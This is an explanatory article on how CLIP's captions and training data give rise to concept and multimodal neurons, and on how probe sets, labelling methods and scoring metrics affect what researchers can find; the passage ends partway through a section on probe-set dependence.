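# How training captions and web images shape concept neurons in vision-language models

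## CLIP, its captions and its neurons

CLIP, short for Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training, is a neural network that scores how well a picture and a piece of text go together. OpenAI introduced it in early 2021, and the name now also refers to the training method, which other groups have applied to their own image collections. The network learns from pictures on the web and their captions, without being given a list of people or places to learn. A caption here is any text that somebody put next to the picture, such as a title, a user's description or the alt text that a web page supplies for people who cannot see the image.

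Some neurons in a trained CLIP model respond to one recognisable subject. A well-known example responds to photographs of Spider-Man, drawings of him and the printed word "spider". The captions may be the cause, because CLIP is trained to match images with their captions.

### Two encoders and one loss

A CLIP model has an image encoder, which turns a picture into a list of numbers called an embedding, and a text encoder, which turns a caption into an embedding of the same length. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained eight versions. For the image encoder, five used a ResNet, a convolutional network that passes small filters across the picture, and three used a Vision Transformer, which cuts the picture into patches. They trained both encoders from scratch on 400 million image-caption pairs, which they had gathered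 with 500,000 text queries. The queries included every word that occurs at least 100 times in English Wikipedia and the names of articles above a certain search volume, so well-known people and places were among them.

CLIP's developers first trained a network to predict each caption's exact words. It learned to recognise the classes of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, three times more slowly than a crude baseline that ignored word order. They then replaced the baseline's word prediction with an easier task, matching each image in a batch to its caption, which made it another four times more efficient. An image's embedding therefore needs only enough information to distinguish its own caption from the others in the batch.

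Write $s_{ij}$ for the score of image $i$ with caption $j$: the cosine of the angle between their embeddings, divided by a number $\tau$ called the temperature. The contrastive loss, the quantity that training pushes down, is

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[-\ln\frac{e^{s_{ii}}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{s_{ij}}}\;-\;\ln\frac{e^{s_{ii}}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{s_{ji}}}\right]$$

The first term is small when image $i$ scores higher with its own caption than with the other captions, and the second is small when caption $i$ scores higher with its own image than with the other images. Training also adjusts the temperature, which Radford and colleagues started at 0.07 and kept from falling below 0.01. Their batches held 32,768 pairs, so an encoder that gave every pair the same score would have a loss of ln 32,768, or about 10.4, per image.

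### Two politicians at a podium

A batch might contain just two photographs, each of a different politician at a podium, with captions that name them. An image encoder that cannot tell the politicians apart gives both photographs the same embedding. Its loss is then lowest when both names score equally, which gives each a probability of one half and a loss of ln 2 = 0.693 per image. Scoring one name higher increases the average loss, because the loss rises more on one photograph than it falls on the other. If the encoder separates the two people so that the right caption scores 3 higher than the wrong one, the loss drops to ln(1 + e⁻³) = 0.049 per image. At the lowest temperature, that lead requires a difference of only 0.03 in cosine similarity.

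If both captions instead read "a politician speaks", the text encoder gives them identical embeddings, so they score equally with every picture, whatever the image encoder does. The image-to-caption loss stays at 0.693 and gives the image encoder no signal to change. The caption-to-image loss also can't fall below 0.693, and it reaches that value only if both photographs score equally with the shared caption, so training doesn't reward the image encoder for telling the people apart.

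In a real batch, the politicians appear among thousands of other pairs, most of them easy to rule out. If k lookalikes remain and the model can't tell them apart, the loss is about ln k per image, or 2.3 for ten lookalikes. The lookalikes will mostly be other politicians. Radford and colleagues took at most about 20,000 pairs per query, and a name at that limit would supply only 1.6 pairs to an average batch, assuming no other query added pictures of the same person.

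By this arithmetic, representing a name helps the image encoder, and experiments with altered captions support this. In *Two Effects, One Trigger*, Schrodi, Hoffmann and colleagues (2024) trained five small CLIP models on pictures of handwritten digits that varied in colour, thickness, size and other properties. Each model's captions always mentioned one property, which differed between models, plus another drawn at random. Each model's embeddings became biased towards the property that its captions always mentioned, and the effect was larger in the image encoder than in the text encoder.

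Schrodi and colleagues found that most of the CLIP-style models they tested favoured objects over attributes, such as colours, even though words for attributes outnumber words for objects in LAION-2B, a public set of about two billion image-caption pairs from the web. They argue that this preference depends on how often captions mention a thing when the picture shows it, rather than on raw word counts. In the podium example, that would be the share of a politician's photographs whose captions name the politician, which can be high even if the politician is rare in the data overall.

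In *On the Value of Cross-Modal Misalignment in Multimodal Representation Learning*, Cai, Liu and colleagues (2025) proved a similar result for an idealised loss related to the contrastive loss. When this loss is minimised, the embeddings depend only on the scene properties that the captions report without error. In a simulation with ten independent properties, a second network could predict the captioned ones from the embeddings almost perfectly (R², the share of variation explained, was near 1) and the omitted ones hardly at all (near 0). When the properties were correlated, some omitted ones became partly predictable. An encoder trained on captions like "a politician speaks" might therefore still learn something about who is speaking if the captions also mention, for example, the country, and the country is correlated with the person.

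The podium argument is incomplete, however. The loss depends only on scores, so any cue that separates the photographs can lower it, such as a face, a flag or the lettering on the podium. The loss also applies to the embedding as a whole, so it does not require a name to have its own unit.

### Neurons and directions

A neuron is one unit, or channel, of the network. Its activation is a single number for each image or, in a convolutional layer, for each location in the image. The activations of a layer form a vector with one axis per neuron. A direction is any fixed combination of those axes, with positive or negative weights, and the simplest direction is a single neuron.

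A concept neuron is a neuron whose strong activations mostly occur in response to one recognisable subject. If it responds to photographs, drawings and printed words for that subject, it is a multimodal neuron. Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021), in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, borrowed the term "multimodal" from neuroscience, where a 2005 letter in *Nature* had described human neurons that responded to Halle Berry in photographs, in drawings and as a written name. The closest match they found in CLIP was the Spider-Man neuron. By contrast, a face detector from an older image classifier responded to photographs of faces but not significantly to drawings or text. The printed word reaches a CLIP neuron as pixels through the image encoder, without involving the text encoder.

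A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated subjects. Goh and colleagues found one that responds to Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip. The similar spellings seem to be the link, though they could not rule out coincidence.

The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a direction spread across many neurons. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed how this can happen in a small network given five features to store in two dimensions. When the features were present most of the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the others. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, arranged as two pairs of opposite directions, and at 90% it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. Directions this crowded interfere,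 because one active feature registers as weak activity in its neighbours, but rare features are seldom active at the same time. Spaces with many dimensions can hold far more nearly perpendicular directions than they have axes.

Named people fit that description well, since any given person is absent from almost every picture on the web. Elhage and colleagues said it was very unclear how far their toy results carry over to real networks. The idea that concepts are spread over several units is much older than CLIP. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces it back to work by Geoffrey Hinton in 1986.

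OpenAI reported that CLIP could often recognise that a staff member's photograph was taken in San Francisco, and could sometimes identify the neighbourhood. The researchers looked for a San Francisco neuron but found none, and they could not neatly break the city down into neurons for things like "California" and "city". They suspected that the information lies along a direction in the model's activation space, or in some more complicated shape.

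A sparse autoencoder is a tool for finding such directions. It is a second network, which researchers train on the activations of the first. It takes a layer's activation vector $v$ and computes a longer list of features $\phi$, most of them zero, from which it rebuilds the vector as $\hat{v}$. In the simplest version it minimises

$$\lVert v-\hat{v}\rVert_2^2+\lambda\lVert \phi\rVert_1$$

where the first term punishes errors in the copy and the second punishes having many features active at once. Each feature then has a direction of its own, which researchers can examine as they would a neuron. The copy is never exact, and Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues (2026), in *DUNE*, warn that the error can degrade the model's performance if the copy replaces the original.

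### What a sample of 50 neurons contained

Goh and colleagues studied neurons in the last convolutional layer of the image encoder in four CLIP ResNets. For each neuron, they looked at the dataset images that activated it most, synthetic images optimised to activate it, and the English words that activated it most when rendered as images. They judged 76% of a sample of 50 neurons from this layer to be interpretable (95% confidence interval 64% to 88%). Another 18% were polysemantic but had parts that made sense, and they did not understand the remaining 6%.

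Those percentages correspond to 38, 9 and 3 neurons, which the researchers sorted by their own judgement. RN50x4, the version they studied most closely, has roughly 2,500 neurons in this layer, so even 6% would mean about 150 that nobody could interpret, though that estimate is based on only three neurons.

Goh and colleagues sorted the readable neurons into families by hand. Some neurons responded to regions, ranging in size from a hemisphere to a city, and some to individual people, such as Donald Trump. Others responded to emotions, religions, holidays, brands, fictional universes, art styles, or traits such as age and gender. Still others responded to a season, an era, a colour, or the number of times something appeared in the picture. One family grouped neurons for abstract ideas that fitted nowhere else. The researchers were more surprised by a few typographic neurons, such as one for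 the ending "-ing", which responded to strings of letters rather than their meaning. The neurons also carry usable information, since a classifier restricted to about three of them per ImageNet class had the right answer among its top five guesses 56.4% of the time.

Later work on the same kind of network suggests that the labels are a little too neat. In *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition*, Bu and Gandelsman (2025) followed each neuron of the last convolutional block through the attention heads that come after it, the parallel channels that pool the image into one embedding. One neuron was most active for butterflies, but its path through one particular head was most active for clothing with butterflies on it. Replacing each neuron's contribution to the embedding with a single direction lowered ImageNet accuracy from 70.7% to 66.9%, while the same replacement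 for neuron-head pairs did not lower it. A neuron with one good label can therefore still contribute several distinct things to the output, and even the pairs remained partly polysemantic.

*Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports a much worse result for neurons. It scores each neuron by how similar its activating images are to one another, and the best original neuron in every layer tested scored 0.01. In one of the two sparse autoencoder designs tested, the best feature scored between 0.57 and 0.73 when the autoencoder was no wider than the layer. The best features of wider autoencoders reached 1.00.

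These low scores do not contradict the 76% figure, because they come from a Vision Transformer, and mostly from its residual stream, the running vector to which each layer adds its results. Elhage and colleagues see no reason to expect concepts to line up with single neurons in the residual stream, but some reason to expect it in convolutional layers. The score also weights every image by its activation, while someone inspecting top images sees only those that activate the neuron most strongly. The finding that most CLIP neurons are interpretable is therefore about the strongest responses in one layer of one family of networks.

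Goh and colleagues were wary of the term "concept neuron", which neuroscientists have sometimes used for similar cells in the brain, because they thought it might lead people to read too much into the artificial ones. The neurons they studied also fired, more weakly, for associated things, so a Barack Obama neuron responded to Michelle Obama and a morning neuron to pictures of breakfast. The researchers preferred to think of each neuron as the visual version of a topic, a cluster of things that tend to come up together in text. The term is safe enough as a label for what activates a neuron strongly, as long as nobody takes it to mean that the neuron holds a concept the way a person does.

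The comparison with topics led Goh and colleagues to suggest where the neurons come from. Language models already learn abstract topics from text. When a model is trained to match captions with images, either the text side loses those abstractions or the image side develops visual counterparts. They called the second outcome a kind of "inverse grounding", in which the image side acquires abstract features through its link to language. They offered this as an interpretation and allowed that earlier vision models might contain undiscovered multimodal neurons. An earlier version of the model, trained to predict captions instead of matching them to images, had features that looked much the same, which suggests that the captions are a more likely cause than the contrastive loss.

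### Training set and probe set

Testing that idea requires distinguishing two collections of images. The training set is the image-caption pairs the model learned from. For OpenAI's own models, these are the 400 million pairs, which the company has not released. The probe set is the images a researcher later shows the trained model to find out what its neurons respond to. The probe images that activate a neuron most strongly are called its top-activating images. A probe set needs no captions, and showing it to the model does not change the model.

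Bağcı and colleagues point out that the choice of probe set determines which concepts an analysis can find. A probe set with many spiders but no comic books would make the Spider-Man neuron look like a spider detector. Goh and colleagues had the advantage of access to held-out images from the same source as the training data. Most outside researchers use images from other sources. Bu and Gandelsman, for example, took their top images from ImageNet's validation set.

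Crabbé, Rodríguez and colleagues (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP*, compared CLIP models trained on six different datasets using Broden, a collection of 63,305 images with labels for 1,197 concepts. Because the probe images were the same for every model, they cannot explain differences between the models. Most of the models averaged more than ten Broden concepts per direction in the final embedding. But Broden's labels cover scenes, objects, parts, textures, colours and materials, so this count would miss a direction for a particular politician. The sparse autoencoders that scored so well above are also limited by their image set, since they learned their features from CLIP's activations on ImageNet photographs.

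For any neuron, researchers can ask what in the training set made it respond as it does, and whether the images in a probe set can show what it responds to. The first question concerns the training captions and images, and researchers without access to them have to use substitutes. The second requires only the finished model and the probe set. A neuron's top-activating images may look unrelated because the probe set contains none of the thousands of well-captioned examples that the model saw in training.

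## Finding what a neuron responds to

### Top images and pictures of words

Researchers usually begin with the images that activate a neuron most strongly. In a convolutional layer, they first reduce the activations at different locations to one number per image, such as the average. If almost all of these images show Spider-Man, the neuron probably has something to do with Spider-Man.

The images that activate a neuron most strongly may all show Spider-Man but also share a red costume or a comic-book style, and the neuron could be responding to either. Looking only at these top images also misses any pictures of Spider-Man that leave the neuron inactive, and the pictures that activate it moderately, which are much more common than those at the top.

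Goh and colleagues also ranked pictures of English words by how strongly they activated each neuron. This method needs no photographs and is practical for a whole layer. For 64 neurons in RN50x4, or 2.5% of the layer, the top five words were all explicitly geographic. That count misses some region neurons, because a Canada neuron may respond strongly to "hockey", which is not a place name. Allowing for such cases, they estimated that about 4% of the neurons were regional, or up to 8% on a looser definition.

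Pictures of words resemble one another, so a model can have similar activations for unrelated words. The activations for "Terrorism" and "Muslim" had a cosine similarity of about 0.98, mostly because both pictures showed black text on a white background. After the researchers subtracted the average over 10,000 words, "Terrorist" and "Muslims" still had a similarity of 0.52, the highest between "Terrorist" and any word that did not contain "terror". The test also depends on what the model can read. Goh and colleagues found no word in a non-Latin script that the model connected with its meaning.

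### Optimised images and matching captions

Feature visualisation needs no probe set. The researcher starts with an arbitrary image, calculates how changing each pixel would affect the neuron's activation, and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to increase that activation. The resulting image can contain things nobody thought to look for. When Goh and colleagues did this for a South Africa neuron, one of the first images contained the text "Imbewu", which they learned was the title of a South African television drama.

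If a neuron responds to several kinds of picture, the optimisation tends to blend them into nonsense or draw only one. Goh and colleagues therefore steered it towards one theme at a time, such as faces. They trained a linear classifier, with weights $w$, to recognise the theme from the activations $g(x)$ of an earlier layer, and then searched for the image $x$ that maximised

$$f(g(x)) + w^\top\big(g(x)\odot\nabla f(g(x))\big)$$

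where $f$ turns the earlier activations into the neuron's activation and $\odot$ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The gradient $\nabla f$ measures how much each earlier activation matters to the neuron, so the second term rewards signs of a face only where they also affect the neuron. For emotion neurons, this produced smiling, crying and wide-eyed faces.

Because the researcher chooses the theme, a face in an optimised image is weak evidence that the neuron responds mainly to faces. The image also does not show how often real pictures activate the neuron. The technique worked poorly on the largest CLIP models, and Goh and colleagues could not identify why.

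They also used the text encoder to search for the caption that best matched a neuron. Leaving out normalisation, they approximated the score of an image with a caption as $x^\top W t$, where $x$ lists the layer's activations, $t$ is the caption's embedding and $W$ is a fixed matrix. They chose one neuron in $x$ and altered a caption step by step, keeping the changes that raised the score. The best captions for a happiness neuron were about smiles, and those for an incarceration neuron were about inmates and "corrections". But most of the captions read like scrambled social-media posts, and the researchers hand-picked the emotion examples from a set of 28.

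This search finds the captions that score higher for an image when a neuron is more active, which can differ from what activates the neuron. For example, one neuron responds most strongly to question marks but also helps CLIP represent "curious". The approximation ignores differences between parts of the image, so the researchers checked it for the emotion words by artificially raising a neuron's activation on a blank image. The score for the corresponding word rose, as predicted.

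### The Trump neuron at every activation level

To study more than a neuron's strongest activations, Goh and colleagues divided its range of activations, from the most negative to the most positive, into equal intervals. They sampled a fixed number of held-out images for each interval and had to check millions of images to fill the most extreme ones. A person then sorted the images into categories without knowing how strongly each one had activated the neuron. The researchers' suspicions about the neuron influenced the categories, but hiding the activations kept the labeller from seeing Trump in an ambiguous picture just because it had activated the neuron strongly.

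Researchers labelled about 650 images to find what CLIP's Donald Trump neuron responds to. They measured activation in standard deviations from zero, and more than 90% of the images above 30 standard deviations were related to Trump. A value of 30 would be practically impossible under a bell curve, but neuron activations have much thicker tails. Photographs, caricatures, effigies and "Make America Great Again" hats all activate the neuron. Associates such as Mike Pence and Steve Bannon activate it more weakly. CLIP represents most people it recognises with a combination of neurons rather than a dedicated one, and the combination for Pence includes the Trump neuron.

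The labelling also revealed strongly negative activations for pictures connected with black and gay rights, which top images could not have shown. The sample contained only four such pictures, so the researchers searched Google Images for "black rights" and "gay rights" and took ten top results for each. These reliably produced activations between about −3 and −6 standard deviations, with rainbow flags and photographs of Martin Luther King Jr. among the most negative.

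The 90% figure measures precision, which is the share of strongly activating images that show the subject. Recall is the share of all images of the subject that strongly activate the neuron. The plot can't show recall because it uses the same number of images from every activation interval, even though nearly all images have activations close to zero.

In a hypothetical set of a million images, 1,000 show Trump, and 100 activate the neuron above 30 standard deviations, 90 of them showing Trump. Precision is 90%, but recall is 9%. If the other 910 pictures of Trump all produce activations near zero, they make up about 0.09% of the images in that interval, and a sample of 50 from it would probably contain none. The plot would look much the same if the neuron responded strongly to every picture of Trump.

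To measure a neuron's recall, researchers start with pictures of a subject rather than with the neuron's activations. Goh and colleagues searched for pictures of Trump and ten other people "giving a speech at a microphone", kept those that clearly showed the person's face, and compared the median activations. The neuron responded most to Trump's pictures, and its responses to the others roughly matched how closely one would associate them with him. This is decent evidence that the neuron rarely misses Trump in that setting, though image-search results may not represent all pictures of a person.

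The researchers labelled more than 400 images for an East Africa neuron and found that the strongest activations came from flags, country names and other national associations. The medium activations, which are far more common, seemed to be mostly about people's ethnicity. A label based on the top images would therefore describe only a minority of the pictures that activate this neuron.

### Automatic labels

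Labelling 650 images for each of the roughly 2,500 neurons in that layer would take about 1.6 million judgements, so researchers have tried to automate the work. Network Dissection, from 2017, compares the locations where a neuron is most active with outlines that people drew around objects in the Broden images. It divides the area of overlap by the total area the two cover, a measure called intersection over union, and assigns a concept if the result exceeds 0.04. It can only return concepts that Broden contains. MILAN, from 2022, generates its own descriptions with a model trained on people's descriptions of sets of top-activating images.

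*CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) replaced the human annotations with a CLIP model. The method uses a set of unlabeled probe images and a list of candidate words, normally the 20,000 most common in English. CLIP scores every image against every word. The network being examined then processes the same images, and the method records each neuron's activations. Each neuron is labeled with the word whose scores best match its activations. For example, a neuron is labeled "nursery" if that word scores highly on the images that activate the neuron and poorly on the rest.

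The choice of matching rule makes a large difference. Cosine similarity did poorly, probably because it gave too much weight to the many images that barely activate the neuron. Oikarinen and Weng did better with rules based on

$$\log p(t\mid B)-\lambda\log p(t)$$

where $B$ is the set of top-activating images and $t$ is a candidate word. The first term is high if the word fits those images, and the second penalises words that fit images in general. The number $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. Their preferred version lets an image count as partly in $B$, which avoids a sharp cut-off.

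Oikarinen and Weng tested the labels on the output neurons of an ImageNet classifier, where the correct labels are the class names. CLIP-Dissect's labels scored 0.53, compared with 0.30 for Network Dissection and 0.28 for MILAN, on a scale where identical text scores 1. The score rose to 0.97 when the candidate words were the ImageNet class names, so much of the error came from the word list. Labels also change with the probe set. In a separate check of 500 randomly chosen neurons, they judged the labels a good match for 65.5% on average.

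The word list would be a serious limitation for CLIP's person neurons, because a list of single words can't include "Halle Berry". Labelling CLIP's neurons with CLIP is also somewhat circular, because CLIP's mistakes in matching words to images carry over into the labels.

Multimodal language models, which accept images as well as text, make the word list unnecessary. Hoang, Vu and Thai (2024), in *LLM-assisted Concept Discovery*, used one to label 512 of the 2,048 neurons in the last layer before pooling in CLIP's ResNet-50. They probed the neurons with a million images from LAION-400M, a smaller collection of the same kind as LAION-2B. For each neuron, they took the 100 images that activated it most, kept the 36 that a CLIP encoder placed closest together, and shrank them to fit in a single grid. They asked GPT-4V, an OpenAI model, what the images had in common. Early answers were sometimes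 as vague as "a variety of objects in different settings", so they added examples of bad answers to the final prompt.

MILAN had labelled 168 of the 512 neurons "text". For many of these, the new method identified the specific word or kind of text, such as text from video games, that activated the neuron. The label "text" may be correct for all 168, but it does not distinguish between neurons that respond to different words.

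However, the filtering step discards 64 of the top 100 images to leave one clear subject, so a polysemantic neuron's other meanings can be lost before the images reach the language model. *LINE* (2026), a newer method that refines its labels over repeated rounds, reports state-of-the-art results but acknowledges that it may similarly explore only one direction when a neuron is polysemantic.

Hoang and colleagues then checked each label with generated images. They used a language model to list five closely related concepts and write captions that contained one concept but not the other, and an image generator to turn the captions into 50 examples and 50 counterexamples. The score is the share of example-counterexample pairs in which the example activates the neuron more. For one neuron, the label "nfl team merchandise" scored 0.984 against alternatives such as tennis merchandise, meaning the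 example activated the neuron more in 2,460 of the 2,500 pairs. This is good evidence against the alternatives tested, but the neuron may also respond to something unrelated.

### From the neuron to the output

Most of these methods describe what activates a neuron. *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP* (Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt, 2024) instead examines how a neuron affects the final embedding. In the Vision Transformers it studies, measuring a neuron's direct contribution to the embedding reveals little because that contribution is negligible. Switching the neuron off is not very informative either, because other neurons encode the same information and make up for the loss.

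Their "second-order lens" follows a neuron's output through all the later attention heads and from there straight to the embedding. For neuron $n$ and image $I$, the effect is

$$\phi_n(I)=\sum_{l,h,i} p_i(I)\,a_i^{l,h}(I)\;\big(P\,W^{l,h}w_n\big)$$

where $p_i$ is the neuron's activation at image patch $i$, and $a_i^{l,h}$ is the weight that head $h$ in layer $l$ gives that patch. The vector $w_n$ is what the neuron adds to the residual stream when active, and the matrices $W^{l,h}$ and $P$ carry it to the embedding. The part in brackets is the same for every image, so the image only determines how much of each vector reaches the output.

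In the ViT-B-32 model, Gandelsman and colleagues replaced all the second-order effects of one late layer with their averages, and ImageNet accuracy fell to 29.6%. When they did the same to the neurons' overall effects, accuracy fell only to 52.3%, because the rest of the network partly compensated. Each neuron's second-order effect was significant for fewer than 2% of images. Replacing it with its average caused a significant drop in accuracy when they did so on the images with the largest effects, but hardly any change on the images outside that 2%. This partly supports looking at a neuron's top images, but 2% of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images would be 1,000, far more than people usually look at for one neuron.

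Gandelsman and colleagues found that a single direction in the embedding space described each neuron's effect well. Captions have embeddings in the same space, so the researchers could write each direction as a weighted sum of the embeddings of a few texts from a large pool. One neuron's top words were "motorhome", "yacht", "cirrus" and "cabriolet", and its top images showed both boats and cars. The method can report several meanings where CLIP-Dissect would return one word. But four words describe a neuron only roughly, since it took 128 texts per neuron to approach the model's original accuracy. The analysis also left out any effect the neurons have on later heads' attention patterns.

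The approach works less well in the ResNets that Goh and colleagues studied, where using one direction per neuron loses some accuracy. In one example from Bu and Gandelsman, a neuron's top images show routers, but the texts with the largest weights for the whole neuron are "kobe", "alfa" and "redmond". When they followed the neuron through one attention head, the top text was "routers".

### Which scores to trust

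With so many labelling methods, researchers need a way to tell good labels from bad ones, and the most common test is to show people a neuron's top images and ask whether the label fits. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, illustrate the problem with six images: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. An imaginary "pets" neuron is active on the dogs and the cat only. Four labels then score as follows:

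| Label | Share of active images that fit the label | Share of fitting images that are active | Intersection over union |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The first column corresponds to the usual test with top images, and it cannot separate "pet" from "animal". The second cannot separate "pet" from "dog". (Oikarinen and colleagues call the first column recall and the second precision, the reverse of Goh and colleagues' usage, because they treat the label as a prediction of the neuron's activation.)

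The Trump neuron's 90% is the share of images activating the neuron that fit the label, so a broader label such as "American politics" would score at least as well. However, other American politicians in the speech photographs activated the neuron less than Trump did, which is evidence against the broader label.

Oikarinen and colleagues turned the example into two tests for scoring methods. In one, they started with a correct label for a neuron and randomly unmarked half of the images marked as fitting it, which makes the label too narrow. In the other, they marked random extra images until the number had doubled, which makes the label too broad. A reliable score should fall in both cases. Only five of the 18 scores passed: correlation, cosine similarity, F1, intersection over union and the area under the precision-recall curve. The top-image score never fell when the label was made too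 broad.

Most of the failures happen because concepts are rare. If a neuron is active on exactly 10 of 10,000 images and a label fits those 10 plus 10 others, the label's accuracy is still 99.9%, but its correlation with the neuron's activation drops from 1 to 0.71. Sampling can also make a good metric unreliable. Correlation passed easily on full data, but when half the sample came from the top images and half was random, a label that was too broad lowered the score for only about 60% of neurons. Tests on generated images, like the one for the NFL neuron, tend to favour labels that are too specific, because the generated images cover only part of what a neuron might respond to.

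Using correlation properly means judging images from across the whole probe set, which costs about $600 per label for 50,000 images. *Beyond Top Activations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) cut this to $2.16. It used SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP, to choose the most informative images, and corrected statistically for that choice. People judged images wrongly about 23% of the time, so it also combined several people's answers in a way that accounted for this error rate. With a rare concept, most of the images a single rater marked would be mistakes. If 10 images in 1,000 show the concept, the rater would correctly mark about 8 of them and wrongly mark about 228 others.

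They then compared five labelling methods on 100 neurons from each of two ImageNet-trained networks. Even the best method's labels had an average correlation of only about 0.2 with the neurons' activations. A label with a correlation of 0.2 accounts for about 4% of the variation in activation. Two recent methods based on language models did no better than simpler ones, because focusing on the images that activated each neuron most made their labels too specific, and because their descriptions varied more in quality.

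The best method was Linear Explanations, which fits its labels to the whole range of activations. Its lead over CLIP-Dissect is less certain than its lead over the others, because it was statistically significant only when the researchers combined the human ratings with SigLIP's estimates. Linear Explanations had also used SigLIP to choose its labels. Neither network tested was a CLIP model, so the 0.2 may not carry over to neurons for people or places.

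A low score may also arise because the labelling method chose a poor label or because the unit has no short description. *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2026) makes this point about the features of sparse autoencoders. For the ImageNet networks, the second cause seems to explain at least part of the low scores. When Linear Explanations could combine several concepts instead of choosing one, its correlation in an automated version of the test rose from 0.24 to 0.38 in the ResNet and from 0.30 to 0.35 in the Vision Transformer.

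## Why some neurons show no clear examples

When a probe set contains no pictures of a neuron's subject, the neuron's top-activating images are hard to tell apart from those of a neuron with no single subject. How often this happens depends on the number of probe images and their source.

### Half an example in 50,000 images

Suppose a concept appears in a fraction $p$ of all images and a researcher draws $N$ of them at random. The expected number of examples is $Np$, and the chance of drawing none is

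$$(1-p)^N \approx e^{-Np}$$

If a concept appears in 1 of every 100,000 images, a random sample of 50,000 images contains 0.5 examples of it on average and has a 61% chance of containing none.

| Random images | Expected examples, concept in 1 of 100,000 | Chance of none | Expected examples, concept in 1 of 1,000,000 | Chance of none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 0.2 | 82% | 0.02 | 98% |
| 50,000 | 0.5 | 61% | 0.05 | 95% |
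| 1,000,000 | 10 | 0.005% | 1 | 37% |
| 5,000,000 | 50 | practically 0 | 5 | 0.7% |

To identify what a neuron responds to, a researcher needs several images that share a subject and little else. If a concept appears in one of every 100,000 images, a set of 50,000 has only a 9% chance of containing at least two examples, while a training set of 400 million pairs would contain about 4,000.

These frequencies are realistic for CLIP. Radford and colleagues took at most about 20,000 pairs per query, so a subject that entered the dataset through only one query would make up at most 1 in 20,000 training pairs. Even at that limit, 50,000 random training images would contain 2.5 examples on average, and there would be an 8% chance that they contained none.

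When a probe set has no clear examples of a neuron's concept, the neuron still has top images, because some image must activate it most. These are often pictures of related things. The Trump neuron also responds, but more weakly, to Mike Pence and Steve Bannon, so in a probe set without Trump they might be its top images, and it would look like a neuron for conservative politicians. In a probe set without flags or country names, the East Africa neuron would seem to be mostly about ethnicity. If the related pictures are missing too, the top images may have nothing obvious in common.

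Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, worked out how far a label's score on a probe set can be from its true value. One score they studied is AUROC, the chance that a random picture of the concept activates the neuron more than a random picture without it. A useless label scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the error is no more than

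$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\rho(1-\rho)N}}$$

where $\rho$ is the share of probe images that show the concept. For a rare concept, $1-\rho$ is nearly 1, so the bound depends almost entirely on $\rho N$, the number of examples. With ten examples and $\delta = 0.05$, the bound is 0.43, which is too wide to tell a useless label from a very good one. Reducing it to 0.1 takes about 184 examples, or 18 million random images if the concept is in 1 of 100,000. If the researcher is choosing between 20,000 candidate words, the same guarantee for all of them requires about 680 examples. These are worst-case bounds, and typical errors will be smaller.

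Yan and colleagues also simulated a concept that appears in 1 of 1,000 images, and counted a neuron as active on its top 5% of images. The neuron was active on 90% of the concept's images, but these were only 1.8% of all the images that activated it. A sample of the activating images would therefore show almost entirely other subjects.

### Images of the wrong kind

So far, the probe images have come from the same source as the training images. If they come from a different source, the relevant frequency is the concept's frequency in that source. A million images from a source where the concept is 100 times rarer than in the training source would contain 0.1 examples on average, with a 90% chance of none. If the concept never appears in the probe source, the expected number is zero for any $N$.

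ImageNet is a good example because many researchers use it. Of its 1,000 classes, 118 are dog breeds, and none is a celebrity, a company logo or a meme. A few classes, such as comic books and web sites, include some drawings and printed words, and photographs in other classes sometimes happen to include lettering. The standard set also dates from 2012, while OpenAI collected CLIP's training data in 2019, so adding more photographs from 2012 would not help with someone who became famous in 2016.

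Oikarinen and Weng's results separate the effect of the number of probe images from the effect of their kind. They used CLIP-Dissect to label the output neurons of one ImageNet classifier, changing only the probe images and keeping the same 20,000 candidate words. The labels' similarity to the correct class names was 0.53 with ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, 0.39 with Broden and 0.37 with CIFAR-100, a collection of tiny photographs in 100 classes. Broden has about 63,300 images, more than the ImageNet validation set, so a shortage of images doesn't explain its lower score. Adding Broden to the ImageNet images didn't raise the score, which was 0.52. The small size of the CIFAR-100 photographs may account for part of that set's lower score.

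In the same study, however, CLIP-Dissect found the right breed for 46 of the classifier's 118 dog-breed neurons using a probe set that contained no dogs. It could do this because it compares graded scores over the whole probe set. A neuron for huskies presumably responds a little to wolves, and CLIP presumably also gives pictures of wolves a slightly higher score for "husky". The method can therefore sometimes identify a concept that is missing from the probe set, if the set contains things that resemble it. Dogs resemble many other animals, but photographs of furniture and birds seem less likely to reveal a neuron for one particular politician.

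The guarantees from Yan and colleagues don't solve this problem, because they assume that the probe images are a random sample of the images the researcher wants to draw conclusions about. A larger sample of ImageNet gives a more reliable answer about images like those in ImageNet. Yan and colleagues also propose redrawing the probe set many times from its own images to see whether a neuron's label changes. This is a useful test of whether the label depends on a few images that happened to be included, but it can't add kinds of images that the probe set lacks.

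### Pool tables and horses

In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) tested how much a neuron's label depends on the probe set. They took a small ResNet that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene and labelled its neurons with Network Dissection, which matches neurons to outlined objects. They did this twice, once with ADE20k (19,733 images) and once with Pascal (10,103 images), which are both parts of Broden.

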